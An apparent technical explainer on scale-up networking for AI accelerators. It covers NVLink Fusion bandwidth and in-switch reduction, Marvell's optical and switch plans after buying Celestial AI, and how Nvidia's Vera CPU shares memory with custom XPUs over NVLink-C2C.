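Measurements on GPUs are consistent with this. *Zero-SM NCCL* (2026) found that, for large messages between B200 GPUs, bypassing the GPU's processing units was at least as fast as using them. The bypass also frees those units for calculation. According to Jiang and colleagues, saturating the links during an all-reduce takes about 5 per cent of an H100 GPU's units. Direct access helps with small messages. On four GB200 GPUs, a small all-reduce took 11.0 microseconds with the older ring method in NCCL, Nvidia's communication library. Shen and colleagues cut that to 2.37 microseconds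 using stores issued by the processing units, and Llama 3.1 70B then produced each word 8.7 per cent sooner.

An XPU designed for training or for large batches of requests could thus work well with DMA engines alone, so its designers would not need to connect every processing element to the remote address space. For an XPU that has to answer individual users quickly, connecting every processing element is probably worth the extra circuitry.

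### How much data the network can carry

A fifth-generation rack has 18 switch chips, two in each of nine switch trays, and each accelerator has 18 NVLink ports. Each port links to a different switch chip, as *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes for the GB300 version. Any two accelerators are therefore one switch apart, and one can send data to another at full bandwidth by spreading it over all 18 switches. If four GPUs were wired directly to each other, each would have to divide its links among the other three and could use only a third of its bandwidth to reach any one of them.

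Each link carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, or 100 counting both, so 18 links give 1.8 terabytes per second. The total for the rack is the same from either end of the cables:

- 72 accelerators × 1.8 TB/s = 129.6 TB/s,
- 18 switch chips × 72 ports × 0.1 TB/s = 129.6 TB/s.

In fifth-generation NVLink, 72 accelerators with 1.8 terabytes per second each have a total bandwidth of 129.6 terabytes per second, which Nvidia rounds to 130. The sixth generation doubles the bandwidth per accelerator to 3.6 terabytes per second, for a total of 259.2, which Nvidia rounds to 260.

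Nvidia doubled the bandwidth by doubling the number of links and switch chips. Each sixth-generation tray has four switch chips, which together handle 28.8 terabytes per second. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* counts nine trays per rack, so the rack has 36 switch chips. Each handles 28.8 ÷ 4 = 7.2 terabytes per second, the same as a fifth-generation chip. Nvidia's specifications also list 36 links per GPU, which matches one link to each switch chip at the old speed of 100 gigabytes per second.

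| | Fourth generation | Fifth generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per accelerator, both directions | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| Links per accelerator | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Largest NVLink domain listed | 8 | 72 | 72 |
| Switch chips in a 72-accelerator rack | – | 18 | 36 |
| Total bandwidth of the largest domain | 7.2 TB/s | 130 TB/s | 260 TB/s |

All the bandwidth figures in the table add sending and receiving together, so a byte sent from one accelerator to another counts twice. A sixth-generation rack can therefore move at most about 130 terabytes of distinct data per second between its accelerators, and a fifth-generation rack about 65.

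Each accelerator also divides its bandwidth among everything it sends. Nvidia's product page lists 3.6 terabytes per second between "every GPU pair", but a pair gets that rate only while neither GPU is communicating with others. If an XPU sends equal amounts to all 71 of its neighbours, each receives about 25 gigabytes per second. Models that route words to experts on many different chips produce roughly this kind of traffic.

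Nvidia gives different bandwidth figures for custom XPUs. Its product page for NVLink Fusion and its post about Amazon's adoption of the technology both give 3.6 terabytes per second per XPU. A September 2026 Nvidia post about d-Matrix, a maker of inference chips that has adopted NVLink Fusion, gives 3. The figure of 3 appears in a general list of questions and answers, so it does not seem to describe a limit of d-Matrix's chip. It may be rounded or an estimate of usable bandwidth, but Nvidia does not explain it. The figure of 3.6 agrees with the switch capacity and with the total of 260 terabytes per second, while 72 × 3 would give only 216.

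Measured transfer speeds come fairly close to the specification. *FlashBoot* (2026), a study of how to load large models quickly, measured 825 to 826 gigabytes per second per GPU for a copy across a GB300 rack, or 92 per cent of the 900 available in one direction. An XPU could be slower if its on-chip network or UCIe port cannot supply data that fast.

Accelerators have needed these increases in NVLink bandwidth because their arithmetic throughput has grown even faster. From Nvidia's A100 to its B200, peak 16-bit throughput rose by a factor of 7.2 while NVLink bandwidth tripled, according to Jiang and colleagues. Nvidia's August 2025 roadmap lists 5.4 terabytes per second for the seventh-generation chiplet, 50% more than the sixth.

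### How the switch adds numbers

NVLink Switch chips can also do some of the arithmetic of an all-reduce. Nvidia calls this SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol). Suppose four XPUs have each calculated partial results for the same four outputs:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPU A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| XPU B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| XPU C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
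| XPU D | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 6 | 12 |

Every XPU needs the bottom row. Without help from the switch, the XPUs can split the work, with A adding up output 1, B adding up output 2, and so on. Each XPU sends three of its partial results to the XPUs responsible for them, adds up the column for its own output, and sends the total to the other three, for six numbers sent in all.

With SHARP, A requests output 1 through a special load instruction. The switch copies the request to all four XPUs, receives 1, 5, 2 and 0, adds them and returns 8 to A. A then sends the 8 in a special store instruction, and the switch writes it into the memory of all four. B, C and D do the same for their outputs. *MSCCL++* (2025), which presents a communication library for AI inference, describes both instructions on Nvidia's GPUs. Each XPU now sends five numbers instead of six, made up of four partial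 results and one total.

The saving increases with the number of XPUs. With 72 XPUs and the data divided into 72 pieces, each XPU sends 142 pieces without the switch's help and 73 with it, a reduction of nearly half. This probably explains why Nvidia's 2025 slides list a fifth-generation rack at 130 terabytes per second for ordinary traffic but 260 for all-reduce. The cables carry at most 130 in either case. The 260 is the speed a network without SHARP would need to finish in the same time, and it is unrelated to the 260 that sixth-generation links physically carry.

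The count covers only the traffic. Jiang and colleagues explain that an all-reduce in the switch also needs two barriers, one to make sure that every GPU's data are ready and one to make sure that the results have arrived everywhere. For small messages, waiting at these barriers matters more than bandwidth, so sending fewer pieces helps less. They found that even with reduction in the switch, all-reduces on eight H200 GPUs serving few requests at a time took up to 49 per cent of the time spent processing prompts and up to 19 per cent of the time spent generating text.

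The researchers also point out that Nvidia's method uses extra time and bandwidth because the switch, after adding the numbers, must send the total to the GPU that requested it, which then sends it back for distribution. They propose a switch that starts the operation itself and distributes the total immediately. In a simulation of eight H200 GPUs, their design sped up all-reduces by up to 1.8 times for small messages and 2.6 times for large ones. The whole model sped up less, by up to 1.12 times when producing words and 1.42 times when reading the prompt. They built a working prototype from programmable chips, but the comparison with Nvidia's switch comes from the simulation.

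The other weakness is that the switch mishandles compressed numbers. To save space, programs often store a value as a small integer or 8-bit number together with a scale, and multiply the two to recover the original. Suppose A stores 1.0 as 100 with a scale of 0.01, and B stores 5.0 as 50 with a scale of 0.1. The total should be 6.0, but the switch ignores the scales and adds 100 to 50, which gives a useless 150. According to Jiang and colleagues, the sixth generation still has this weakness, so common inference programs use 16-bit numbers for all-reduces in the switch even when 8 bits would be accurate enough.

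Nvidia advertises "4x bandwidth efficiency" for SHARP with 8-bit numbers but does not name the baseline. The factor of four could come from replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones, or from replacing 16-bit numbers and also halving how many are sent. A program can get correct 8-bit totals if all the XPUs use the same scale. At a scale of 0.1, for example, stored values of 10 and 50 add up to 60, which represents 6.0. But the XPUs have to agree on the scale beforehand, and small values lose accuracy when the scale must also suit large ones.

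Nvidia lets custom XPUs use functions including multicast and reductions. The special instructions for these are part of Nvidia's GPUs, so an XPU needs its own circuits to issue the same requests. Nvidia's slides also show a version of NCCL with an added layer for XPU hardware, so customers should not have to write all their communication software from scratch.

### Do Nvidia's performance claims apply to custom XPUs?

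Nvidia claims that sixth-generation NVLink has a third of the latency and ten times the packet rate of systems based on off-the-shelf Ethernet. It first made the comparison for GPUs, then repeated it for XPUs in the d-Matrix post. It does not specify the Ethernet equipment, the packet size, or how busy the networks were.

The latency claim is believable. If the same ratio applied to the 0.79 microseconds that Shen and colleagues measured on the previous generation, the Ethernet system would take about 2.4 microseconds, which is reasonable for a message that passes through two ordinary network cards and a switch. However, Nvidia measures from one GPU's memory to another's, so the two measurements cover slightly different paths. A customer choosing a scale-up network would also want a comparison with networks designed for that job, such as UALink or Ethernet adapted for use inside a rack, because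 off-the-shelf Ethernet is easier to beat.

A tenfold packet rate does not mean ten times as much data, because packets vary in size. Sending 1,800 gigabytes per second takes about 14 billion packets per second if each carries 128 bytes, but only about 440 million if each carries 4,096 bytes. The packet rate therefore matters when processing elements make many small loads and stores, and much less when DMA engines copy large blocks. An XPU with only DMA access might gain little from a higher packet rate.

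Nvidia also reports that DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 235B and a simulated model with two trillion parameters generate text up to 2.3 times as fast over NVLink as over "leading" off-the-shelf Ethernet. In an earlier post, Nvidia estimated that each doubling of NVLink bandwidth improves a rack's performance by 1.3 to 1.4 times. At that rate, a 2.3-fold gain would require roughly six to nine times the bandwidth. Either Nvidia compared NVLink with a much slower Ethernet system, or lower latency explains much of the gain. Without the details of the test, nobody can work out how much an XPU would benefit from using NVLink instead of fast Ethernet.

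When Amazon announced that its Trainium4 chip would use NVLink Fusion, Nvidia wrote that connecting 72 accelerators in one NVLink domain gives up to three times "the performance and revenue" for AI inference. According to a footnote, the figure compares fifth-generation GB200 racks with eight-GPU B200 systems. Both contain Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, so the comparison didn't include a custom XPU or an NVLink Fusion chiplet.

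The comparison still shows why a large domain can help. In the eight-GPU systems described in *Zero-SM NCCL*, each GPU has a 400-gigabit network card, which carries 50 gigabytes per second each way. Traffic leaving the group has one eighteenth of the bandwidth available inside it. This badly slows a model whose experts occupy dozens of chips, and putting all 72 chips in one domain removes the bottleneck. A model that runs well on four or eight chips would gain little. The GB200 rack also has different host processors from a typical B200 server, so the domain may not account for the whole difference.

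Custom XPUs can compete on cost without NVLink. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports results from InferenceX, a public benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUs, which use their makers' own scale-up networks, matched and sometimes beat Nvidia's GB300 on cost per word produced. That cost depends on the price and design of the whole system, so cheaper chips may have made up for a slower network.

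The best test would run the same XPU on NVLink and on another network, but nobody has published one. The first opportunity may not come until Amazon launches Trainium4, which it plans to do in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026).

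## What is Marvell's "NVLink Fusion compatible" networking?

Marvell and Nvidia did not name a product when they announced "NVLink Fusion compatible" networking in March 2026. The term most likely refers to optical links, because the companies agreed at the same time to work together on optics. Marvell could also supply chips that refresh the signals in copper cables. It is less likely to be building an NVLink switch, since it has described its scale-up switches as products for rival standards.

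### Which parts Marvell could supply

An NVLink signal travels from the XPU's compute die to Nvidia's chiplet, then along a cable to Nvidia's NVLink Switch. Nvidia makes the chips at both ends of the cable, so Marvell could work on the cable, on the circuits inside the compute die, or on a switch of its own.

| Candidate | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Port and on-chip network inside the XPU | Marvell has offered custom chips with NVLink Fusion since May 2025 | Documented, but normally part of the XPU |
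| Optical engines and photonic links | The companies agreed to collaborate on optics, without naming an NVLink product | Implied |
| Retimers and cable chips | Marvell sells them for other protocols | Speculative |
| A switch that handles NVLink | Marvell's switch plans name other protocols | Speculative |

Marvell's "NVLink Fusion compatible" networking probably includes more than the circuits that connect the compute die to Nvidia's chiplet, because the companies list the networking separately from the XPU. The narrowest reading covers only those circuits, which Marvell has to build for the XPU to use NVLink.

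A retimer is a chip that reads a weakened signal, recovers the bits and sends out a fresh copy. ServerNews' *Marvell представила ретаймер и DSP-чип нового поколения для ИИ-кластеров* (2026) describes a 16-lane Marvell retimer with a total capacity of 3.2 terabits per second. Marvell announced it in October together with a chip for active electrical cables, which are copper cables with signal-restoring chips in their plugs. The retimer supports Ethernet, UALink and ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking, an Open Compute Project effort to adapt Ethernet for traffic between accelerators), but NVLink is not listed. Marvell could make an NVLink version, though it would probably need technical details from Nvidia. A loose precedent is Astera Labs, a company known mainly for retimers, which joined NVLink Fusion when the programme began.

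The case for a switch is weaker. Marvell's *The Switch Roadmap Diversifies* lists larger switches for scale-out networks and scale-up switches for UALink and ESUN. The Teralynx switches that Marvell sells for XPU systems are Ethernet devices, according to its *Scalable Switching Platforms for AI and Cloud Workloads*. An Ethernet switch cannot directly replace an NVLink Switch because the two use different packet formats. For Marvell to make an NVLink switch, Nvidia would have to license its protocol to Marvell, and it would then face a competitor for one of the most valuable parts of the rack. Nvidia might accept that to gain more NVLink customers, but neither company has announced such a licence.

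### Why copper keeps the network inside one rack

Copper weakens a signal more as the frequency rises. At high frequencies, the current concentrates near the surface of the wire, which raises the resistance, and the insulation absorbs more energy. Engineers measure the loss in decibels. Every 10 decibels of loss cuts the signal's power by a factor of ten.

Doubling the frequency multiplies the decibel loss in the metal by about 1.4 and the loss in the insulation by about 2. A cable that loses 10 decibels per metre would lose between 14 and 20 at twice the frequency, leaving 1 to 4 per cent of the power after a metre instead of 10 per cent. Receivers can rebuild a badly weakened signal, but below a certain level they cannot separate it from noise.

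Copper Ethernet cables without amplifying chips have a design reach of about two metres at 100 gigabits per second per lane, and about one metre at 200. A data-centre rack is a little over two metres tall, so cables of about a metre can just reach the top and bottom trays from switches in the middle. If doubling the speed again to 400 gigabits halved the reach, half-metre cables would be too short for the outer trays. Murphy said at an event covered by DataCentreNews UK that at 400 gigabits "we can no longer fully connect the rack with copper".

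Designers can postpone this by using more lanes at the old speed, but every lane needs its own wires, connector pins and space on the edge of the chip. They can also add retimers or active cables, which extend the reach to perhaps three metres at 200 gigabits per lane, enough for a neighbouring rack but not for a row of racks. Each chip that restores the signal uses power and adds some latency.

The short reach also affects rack design. If every accelerator has to sit within a metre of the switches, engineers can enlarge the network only by packing more accelerators into the same space, along with their power supplies and cooling.

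### How optical links reach further

An optical link has a laser that shines steadily, a modulator that varies the light to represent bits, a glass fibre, and a detector that turns the light back into an electrical signal. The fibre absorbs less than a tenth of the light per kilometre. Silicon photonics means making modulators, detectors and light channels on silicon wafers with much the same equipment that makes ordinary chips. Silicon is a poor light source, so manufacturers make the laser from another material and attach it to the chip or place it nearby.

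Most data-centre optics today come in pluggable modules, which technicians push into sockets on the front of a switch or server. This arrangement suits the scale-out network. In a scale-up network, the number of modules gets out of hand. A sixth-generation NVLink connection carries 14.4 terabits per second in each direction, and a fast module carries 1.6:

- each accelerator would need 14.4 ÷ 1.6 = 9 modules,
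- 72 accelerators would need 648,
- the switches would need another 648 at the other end of the fibres.

At about 25 watts each, the 1,296 modules would use 32 kilowatts. They would also take up far more panel space than the trays have.

Co-packaged optics (CPO) avoids most of this by placing the optical parts in the same package as the processor or switch chip. With a pluggable module, the electrical signal has to cross the circuit board to the front panel, where a processor in the module uses a lot of power to clean it up. With CPO, the signal travels only a few millimetres, so the cleaning circuits can be much simpler. Murphy told the audience that CPO is meant to solve "density and power", and that there are far more connections inside a rack than between racks. According to DataCentreNews UK, Marvell showed a CPO switch design there beside a conventional one.

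Repairs are harder with CPO. A technician can replace a faulty module in a minute, but a fault inside the package can put an expensive processor out of service. Lasers fail more often than the other parts, so many designers keep them outside the package in a replaceable unit. The optics also have to work next to a chip that gives off a kilowatt or more of heat.

Longer fibres also add delay. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre in glass, so a one-way trip between an accelerator and a switch 50 metres away takes 250 nanoseconds. If both accelerators in a memory read were that far from the switch, the signals would cross the distance four times, adding a microsecond. The same read takes roughly 1.6 microseconds inside one rack, according to measurements by Shen and colleagues. An optical scale-up network can therefore span a few racks comfortably, but the delay would start to affect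 programs if the network spread across a large hall.

A longer link also doesn't give a switch more ports. Joining 144 accelerators in a single layer would take switch chips with 144 ports, twice the 72 on Nvidia's. The alternative is a second layer of switches, which adds more delay.

### What Marvell bought with Celestial AI

Marvell's main optical technology for scale-up networks is Photonic Fabric, developed by the start-up Celestial AI. Marvell announced in December 2025 that it would buy Celestial for $3.25 billion, with $1 billion in cash and the rest in stock. Celestial's owners can receive up to another $2.25 billion in stock if the business meets revenue targets. The deal closed in February 2026, so Marvell owned the technology when it made its agreement with Nvidia.

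The first product is a chiplet that sits in the same package as an XPU or a switch and carries 16 terabits per second, ten times as much as a fast pluggable module. One chiplet could carry all the traffic of a sixth-generation NVLink connection if that figure is for each direction, but an XPU would need two if it is the total for both directions.

Because Celestial's links can start from the middle of a die, the optics have to work directly above or below hot circuits. Many CPO designs use ring-shaped modulators, which respond to one colour of light and drift away from it as they warm up, so heaters and control circuits have to keep correcting them. Celestial chose electro-absorption modulators, which darken when a voltage is applied. They are larger than rings, but they tolerate a wider range of temperatures, so Celestial can put them where the data are.

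Marvell expects the first substantial revenue between August 2027 and January 2028, the second half of its 2028 financial year. StatementDog's *邁威爾科技 (MRVL) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* gives Celestial's revenue targets as $500 million for 2028 and $1 billion for 2029. The revenue is expected to come at first mainly from the chiplet and a few large customers. The targets are annual rates for the last quarter of each financial year, so $500 million means $125 million in that quarter. This is why Murphy gave a lower forecast in AllMind AI's *Q4 2026 Marvell Technology Inc Earnings Call*, of about $250 million for the whole 2028 financial year from Celestial and XConn together. XConn, which Marvell bought at about the same time, makes switches that connect processors and memory inside servers.

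Amazon's cloud division is Celestial's first lead customer, according to Dolphin Research's *Marvell (Minutes)* (2025). Amazon has also chosen NVLink Fusion for Trainium4, but neither Amazon nor Marvell has announced that Trainium4 will send NVLink traffic over Photonic Fabric. Amazon has several generations of accelerators in development and could use the optics in a different one, or to attach memory.

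### Using Photonic Fabric for memory

Marvell has also developed Photonic Fabric as a way to share memory. ServerNews' *Память вскладчину* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Marvell announced a platform that lets accelerators reach a shared pool of memory over optical links. Marvell argued that inference speed depends increasingly on how fast accelerators can reach and move data in memory, not just on how much arithmetic they can do. *32 TB RAM for your GPUs* (Amir, 2026) describes a 32-terabyte module that up to 16 GPUs can share. Split equally among 16 GPUs, that is 2 terabytes each, about seven times the 288 gigabytes in a leading accelerator.

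The most obvious use is the key-value cache, the data a model keeps about the earlier part of a conversation so that it does not have to process it again for every new word. The size follows from the model's design. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and in each layer it stores a key and a value for 8 attention heads. Each of these has 128 numbers, usually at two bytes each:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per word

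A conversation of 100,000 words therefore needs about 33 gigabytes. An accelerator with 288 gigabytes could hold eight such conversations if it stored nothing else, while the 32-terabyte module could hold about 970. The model could resume an old conversation by fetching the cache from the pool instead of recalculating it. The data needed for the word being generated would still be better kept in HBM, which is much closer to the processor and faster.

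A customer could use such a module in a rack with any scale-up network. ServerNews associates the platform with PCIe 6.0 and CXL, an open standard for attaching memory to processors. The module is therefore evidence that Marvell is turning Celestial's technology into products, but not evidence of an optical version of NVLink.

### What the photonics agreement with Nvidia covers

Marvell and Nvidia state in their March release that they "will also collaborate on silicon photonics technology", but they give no product, date or division of work. Marvell's summary of the partnership lists "optical interconnect solutions" beside silicon photonics, which suggests that the companies have finished links in mind as well as the underlying technology.

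Analysts have interpreted this in different ways. *Nvidia's $2 billion investment in Marvell*, an analysis on IEEE ComSoc's technology blog, argues that NVLink Fusion could give Marvell a significant way to expand the Celestial business. It describes Celestial as a specialist in optical links for scale-up networks and notes that Marvell had completed the purchase only two months earlier. Counterpoint Research's *Beyond NVLink Fusion* (2026) instead treats the NVLink ecosystem and silicon photonics as separate parts of the deal. The word "also" in the release fits this second interpretation better. The companies may be planning optics for Nvidia's Ethernet switches, for example, or components unrelated to custom XPUs.

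An optical NVLink connection would be technically feasible. Nvidia's chiplet could continue to produce NVLink packets, and a Marvell optical engine beside it could convert the electrical signal to light. A second engine would convert it back before it entered the NVLink Switch. The protocol would not need to change, so existing software could access remote memory as before, with slightly more delay. Nvidia would have to agree with Marvell on the electrical signal between the chiplet and the engine, and sell a switch with matching optics. Because the two companies would need to do this work together, it is a sensible guess for what "compatible" networking will become.

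Nvidia has its own optical suppliers and CPO switches, so it does not depend on Marvell for optics. Marvell has continued to expand its optical technology. Benzinga's summary of the first earnings call after the deal reports that Marvell was buying Polariton, a Swiss developer of very fast modulators, to strengthen its silicon photonics. In October, Marvell executives presented optical SerDes circuits on a 2-nanometre process, according to Albertson. The planned purchase of Lumentum would give Marvell its own supply of lasers, and it could then build nearly the whole link, for NVLink or any other network.

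### Why Marvell dropped its native UALink switches

Marvell's scale-up business also supports UALink, an industry standard that AMD, Intel and several cloud companies created so that accelerators from different makers could share memory without NVLink. In June 2025, a month after joining NVLink Fusion, Marvell introduced a set of UALink designs for custom chips. According to Converge Digest, the set includes controllers, 224-gigabit SerDes and the low-latency circuits needed to build a switch. IEEE ComSoc notes that few other major chip companies took part in both NVLink Fusion and UALink.

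Marvell announced on its 1 December 2026 earnings call that it had cancelled its native UALink switches and would concentrate on UALink over Ethernet, ESUN and other Ethernet-based designs, according to Shilov (2026) in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*. Murphy justified the decision with the networking industry saying "Ethernet always wins".

The saying refers to a long series of specialised networks that were faster than Ethernet when they appeared and later lost most of their market to it. Many more companies buy Ethernet equipment, so its makers can spend more on each new generation. A native UALink switch would need its own design and masks for a market that barely exists yet. An Ethernet switch can serve both scale-up and scale-out networks, and Marvell already makes one, the Teralynx T100, with about 100 terabits per second of capacity.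 *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100* (Morgan, 2026) emphasises its radix, the number of ports on the chip.

Radix determines how many accelerators can share one layer of switches. Broadcom (2026), which sells competing Ethernet switches, centres its case for Ethernet on this. Its 102-terabit chip can have 512 ports of 200 gigabits. An XPU with 14.4 terabits per second would have 72 such ports and could connect each to a different switch chip, so 72 chips would join 512 XPUs in a single layer. Broadcom lists the latest proprietary scale-up chips in its comparison at 28.8 terabits, which is the one-way capacity of Nvidia's current NVLink Switch. Broadcom has an interest in the comparison, but its port arithmetic is sound. However, 512 XPUs would not all fit within a metre of their switches, so the network would need optics like Celestial's.

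Ethernet's main disadvantage is that it carries small messages inefficiently. Each frame adds 38 bytes of addresses, checks and spacing, so a frame with a single 128-byte block of data uses 128 ÷ 166 = 77 per cent of the link for the data, before UALink adds its own headers. Packing eight blocks into one frame raises this to 96 per cent, but the first block has to wait for the others. Ordinary Ethernet switches also discard packets when their buffers fill, which is tolerable for a file download but not for a processor waiting for a memory read. Designers of scale-up Ethernet therefore add flow control, which stops a sender before the buffer overflows, and fast retransmission on each link.

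Supporters of native UALink argue that a switch built only for memory traffic will have more predictable delays. This matters because in an all-reduce, every accelerator waits for the slowest message. The first good test should come from AMD, whose Helios racks will initially join 72 accelerators through UALink over Ethernet, with about the same total bandwidth as Nvidia's rack. Other companies, including Astera Labs and Upscale AI, are developing native switches that customers expect in 2027. Operators could then compare native UALink with UALink over Ethernet on the same accelerators.

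Shilov's headline that UALink's adopters are dropping the technology overstates Marvell's decision. UALink over Ethernet keeps UALink's messages for reading and writing remote memory but replaces the network that carries them. Customers could also still use the accelerator controllers from Marvell's 2025 designs with another company's switch. But a standard with fewer switch suppliers is riskier for a company planning an XPU three years ahead.

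### Does the decision favour NVLink Fusion?

NVLink Fusion benefits a little, because customers who want an alternative now have one fewer native UALink supplier. This doesn't mean Marvell has sided with Nvidia, because it is moving its effort towards Ethernet, which competes with NVLink for the same connections. If Marvell's Ethernet products succeed, they could take more business from NVLink than a small number of UALink switches would have.

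AMD's choice of Ethernet for its first racks suggests that Marvell had ordinary commercial reasons for cancelling the switches. The timing may look suspicious because Marvell cancelled them eight months after Nvidia invested $2 billion, but Nvidia has no vote on Marvell's directors. Nvidia itself supports ESUN.

The decision also doesn't show whether Marvell will make an NVLink switch. The engineers who worked on UALink switches have skills that would be useful for one, but Marvell has said it will focus on Ethernet.

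Marvell still has the switches it acquired with XConn. Futurum's *Marvell's XConn Buy Yields a Two-Pronged Open Fabric Play Against NVLink* describes 260-lane chips that use PCIe 6.0 and CXL, and presents them as an open alternative to NVLink. Futurum considers them a well-placed bet, but not a confirmed source of revenue until at least one major XPU maker designs them into a system. PCIe 6.0 lanes are much slower than NVLink lanes, so these switches are better suited to sharing memory or connecting smaller groups of accelerators than to replacing NVLink in a large rack.

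Murphy has described this breadth as Marvell's strategy. In a keynote reported by Converge Digest, he said Marvell had invested roughly $36 billion in acquisitions, research and reshaping its business, and presented the company as a supplier of every kind of AI connection, from links inside a package to links between data centres. That plan gives Marvell good reason to support NVLink for customers who want Nvidia's rack, as well as Ethernet for other customers.

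## What do Vera, ConnectX, BlueField and Spectrum-X do around the XPU?

Even with its own memory and a fast link to its neighbours, an XPU needs other hardware to load programs, open files and reach other racks. Nvidia offers NVLink Fusion customers four products for this. Vera is the host processor, which controls the XPU and gives it extra memory. ConnectX network cards send the XPU's data to other racks through Spectrum-X switches. BlueField is a separate processor that runs the data-centre operator's storage and security software.

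### What a host processor does

An accelerator handles long runs of similar arithmetic well but most other work badly, so it needs a CPU beside it. When someone sends a question to a chatbot, the CPU splits the text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. It chooses which other users' requests to process in the same batch, then puts the operations in a queue that the accelerator reads. The accelerator does the arithmetic and returns the result for the next token. The CPU turns that result into text, sends it to the user and prepares the next round.

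A slow host leaves an expensive XPU idle. If the XPU takes 10 milliseconds per round and the host adds 1 millisecond between rounds, the XPU is idle 9 per cent of the time. AI agents add to the host's work because the programs they write and the searches they run mostly execute on CPUs. Nvidia says a rack of 256 Vera CPUs can run more than 22,500 separate test environments for agents at once, or one per core.

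Aubrey, in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, compares Vera with Grace, the CPU in Nvidia's previous rack:

| | Grace | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 72 | 88 |
| Threads | 72 | 176 |
| Memory, up to | 480 GB | 1.5 TB |
| Memory bandwidth, up to | 512 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| NVLink-C2C, both directions | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |

Vera runs two threads on each core by dividing the core's circuits between them, whereas on most CPUs the threads take turns. Its cores are compatible with Arm's instruction set, so they run existing Arm software. The memory is LPDDR5X, a low-power type common in phones and laptops. It is much slower than HBM, but there is more of it. In Nvidia's own design, two GPUs share one Vera, and its NVLink Fusion slides show two XPUs sharing one in the same way. Each XPU's share of Vera's memory would be 750 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 70B needs 33 gigabytes of working data for a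 100,000-word conversation, so each share could hold the data for about 22 such conversations.

### How NVLink-C2C lets Vera and an XPU share memory

NVLink-C2C connects a CPU to an accelerator, lets each read and write the other's memory directly, and keeps their caches coherent. A cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that holds copies of recently used data, and those copies can go out of date. Suppose the XPU has cached the number 3 from an address in Vera's memory, and a program on Vera then changes the number at that address to 5. Without coherence, the XPU may keep using 3 until software discards the copy. Coherence makes the hardware discard the copy as part of the write, so the XPU's next read fetches 5.

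*Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) describes how this works on Grace Hopper, the first Nvidia product to join a CPU and a GPU this way. The GPU fetches data in 128-byte lines and the CPU in 64-byte lines, so a program that needs one entry from a huge table can fetch a single line without first copying the table. The link also supports atomic operations, so a CPU and an accelerator can safely update the same counter.

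Memory in a shared address space can still vary in speed. *Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* (Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2026) tested one GPU in a GB200, which combines a Grace CPU with two Blackwell GPUs. A simple calculation on long lists of numbers ran at 3,963 gigabytes per second with the data in HBM and at 304 with the data in Grace's memory, a thirteenth of the speed.

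The lower figure is close to what the link can carry. The calculation normally reads two numbers for each one it writes, so about 203 of the 304 gigabytes per second would have travelled towards the GPU. Grace can send 450 gigabytes per second in that direction. If each of its two GPUs gets half, the test used about 90 per cent of the 225 gigabytes per second available.

Software can slow memory access much further. Nvidia's GPUs can use managed memory, in which the system automatically moves blocks of data between CPU and GPU memory. When the GPU first touched data that the CPU had written, Graddon and colleagues measured only 14.1 gigabytes per second, because the program had to wait while the system moved the data. Moving the same data in advance raised the rate to 4,606 gigabytes per second. When a program needed 25 per cent more memory than the GPU had, the rate fell to 968 gigabytes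 per second even with the data moved in advance, because the system kept evicting data that it soon had to bring back.

An XPU would have the same problem with different software. Nvidia's slides list address-management tools that customers can extend for their own chips, but the XPU's designers still have to decide which data to move and when. A bad decision does less harm over a fast coherent link than over PCIe.

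### What an XPU loses by using PCIe

PCIe is the standard connection between CPUs and other devices, and Nvidia's slides show it as the alternative to NVLink-C2C in an XPU rack. A 16-lane PCIe Gen 6 link carries 256 gigabytes per second counting both directions, so Nvidia describes Vera's 1,800 gigabytes per second as seven times faster. But this compares all of Vera's C2C bandwidth with a single PCIe link. If two XPUs share the C2C bandwidth equally but would each have their own PCIe link, each XPU gets 3.5 times the bandwidth it would get over PCIe.

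| | NVLink-C2C | PCIe Gen 6, 16 lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Total, both directions | 1,800 GB/s per Vera | 256 GB/s per link |
| One way, per XPU | 450 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
| Time to fetch a 33 GB conversation | 0.07 seconds | 0.26 seconds |
| Coherent caches on both chips | Yes | No |

A customer could narrow the gap by giving each XPU more PCIe lanes, but matching C2C would take about 112 Gen 6 lanes. Nvidia says Vera has 96 in its Vera Rubin systems, and other devices such as storage drives need some of them.

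More bandwidth would help only up to a point. Two XPUs reading through C2C at full speed would take 900 gigabytes per second from Vera's memory, three quarters of its peak bandwidth, leaving a quarter for programs running on Vera itself.

The difference matters most when an inference system stores old conversations in CPU memory. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) describes a case in which a Qwen model had to fetch the data for about 65,000 earlier tokens to process 64 new ones. The system spent 99 per cent of its time on PCIe transfers.

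The paper says C2C on Nvidia's Grace systems has 14 times the bandwidth of PCIe 5.0, but it treats 900 gigabytes per second as a one-way rate. The one-way rate is 450, so the advantage is about seven times. At that speed, the transfers in the Qwen example would still take 92 per cent of the total time. Even with its higher figure, the paper finds that data movement limits C2C systems when they answer questions about long documents.

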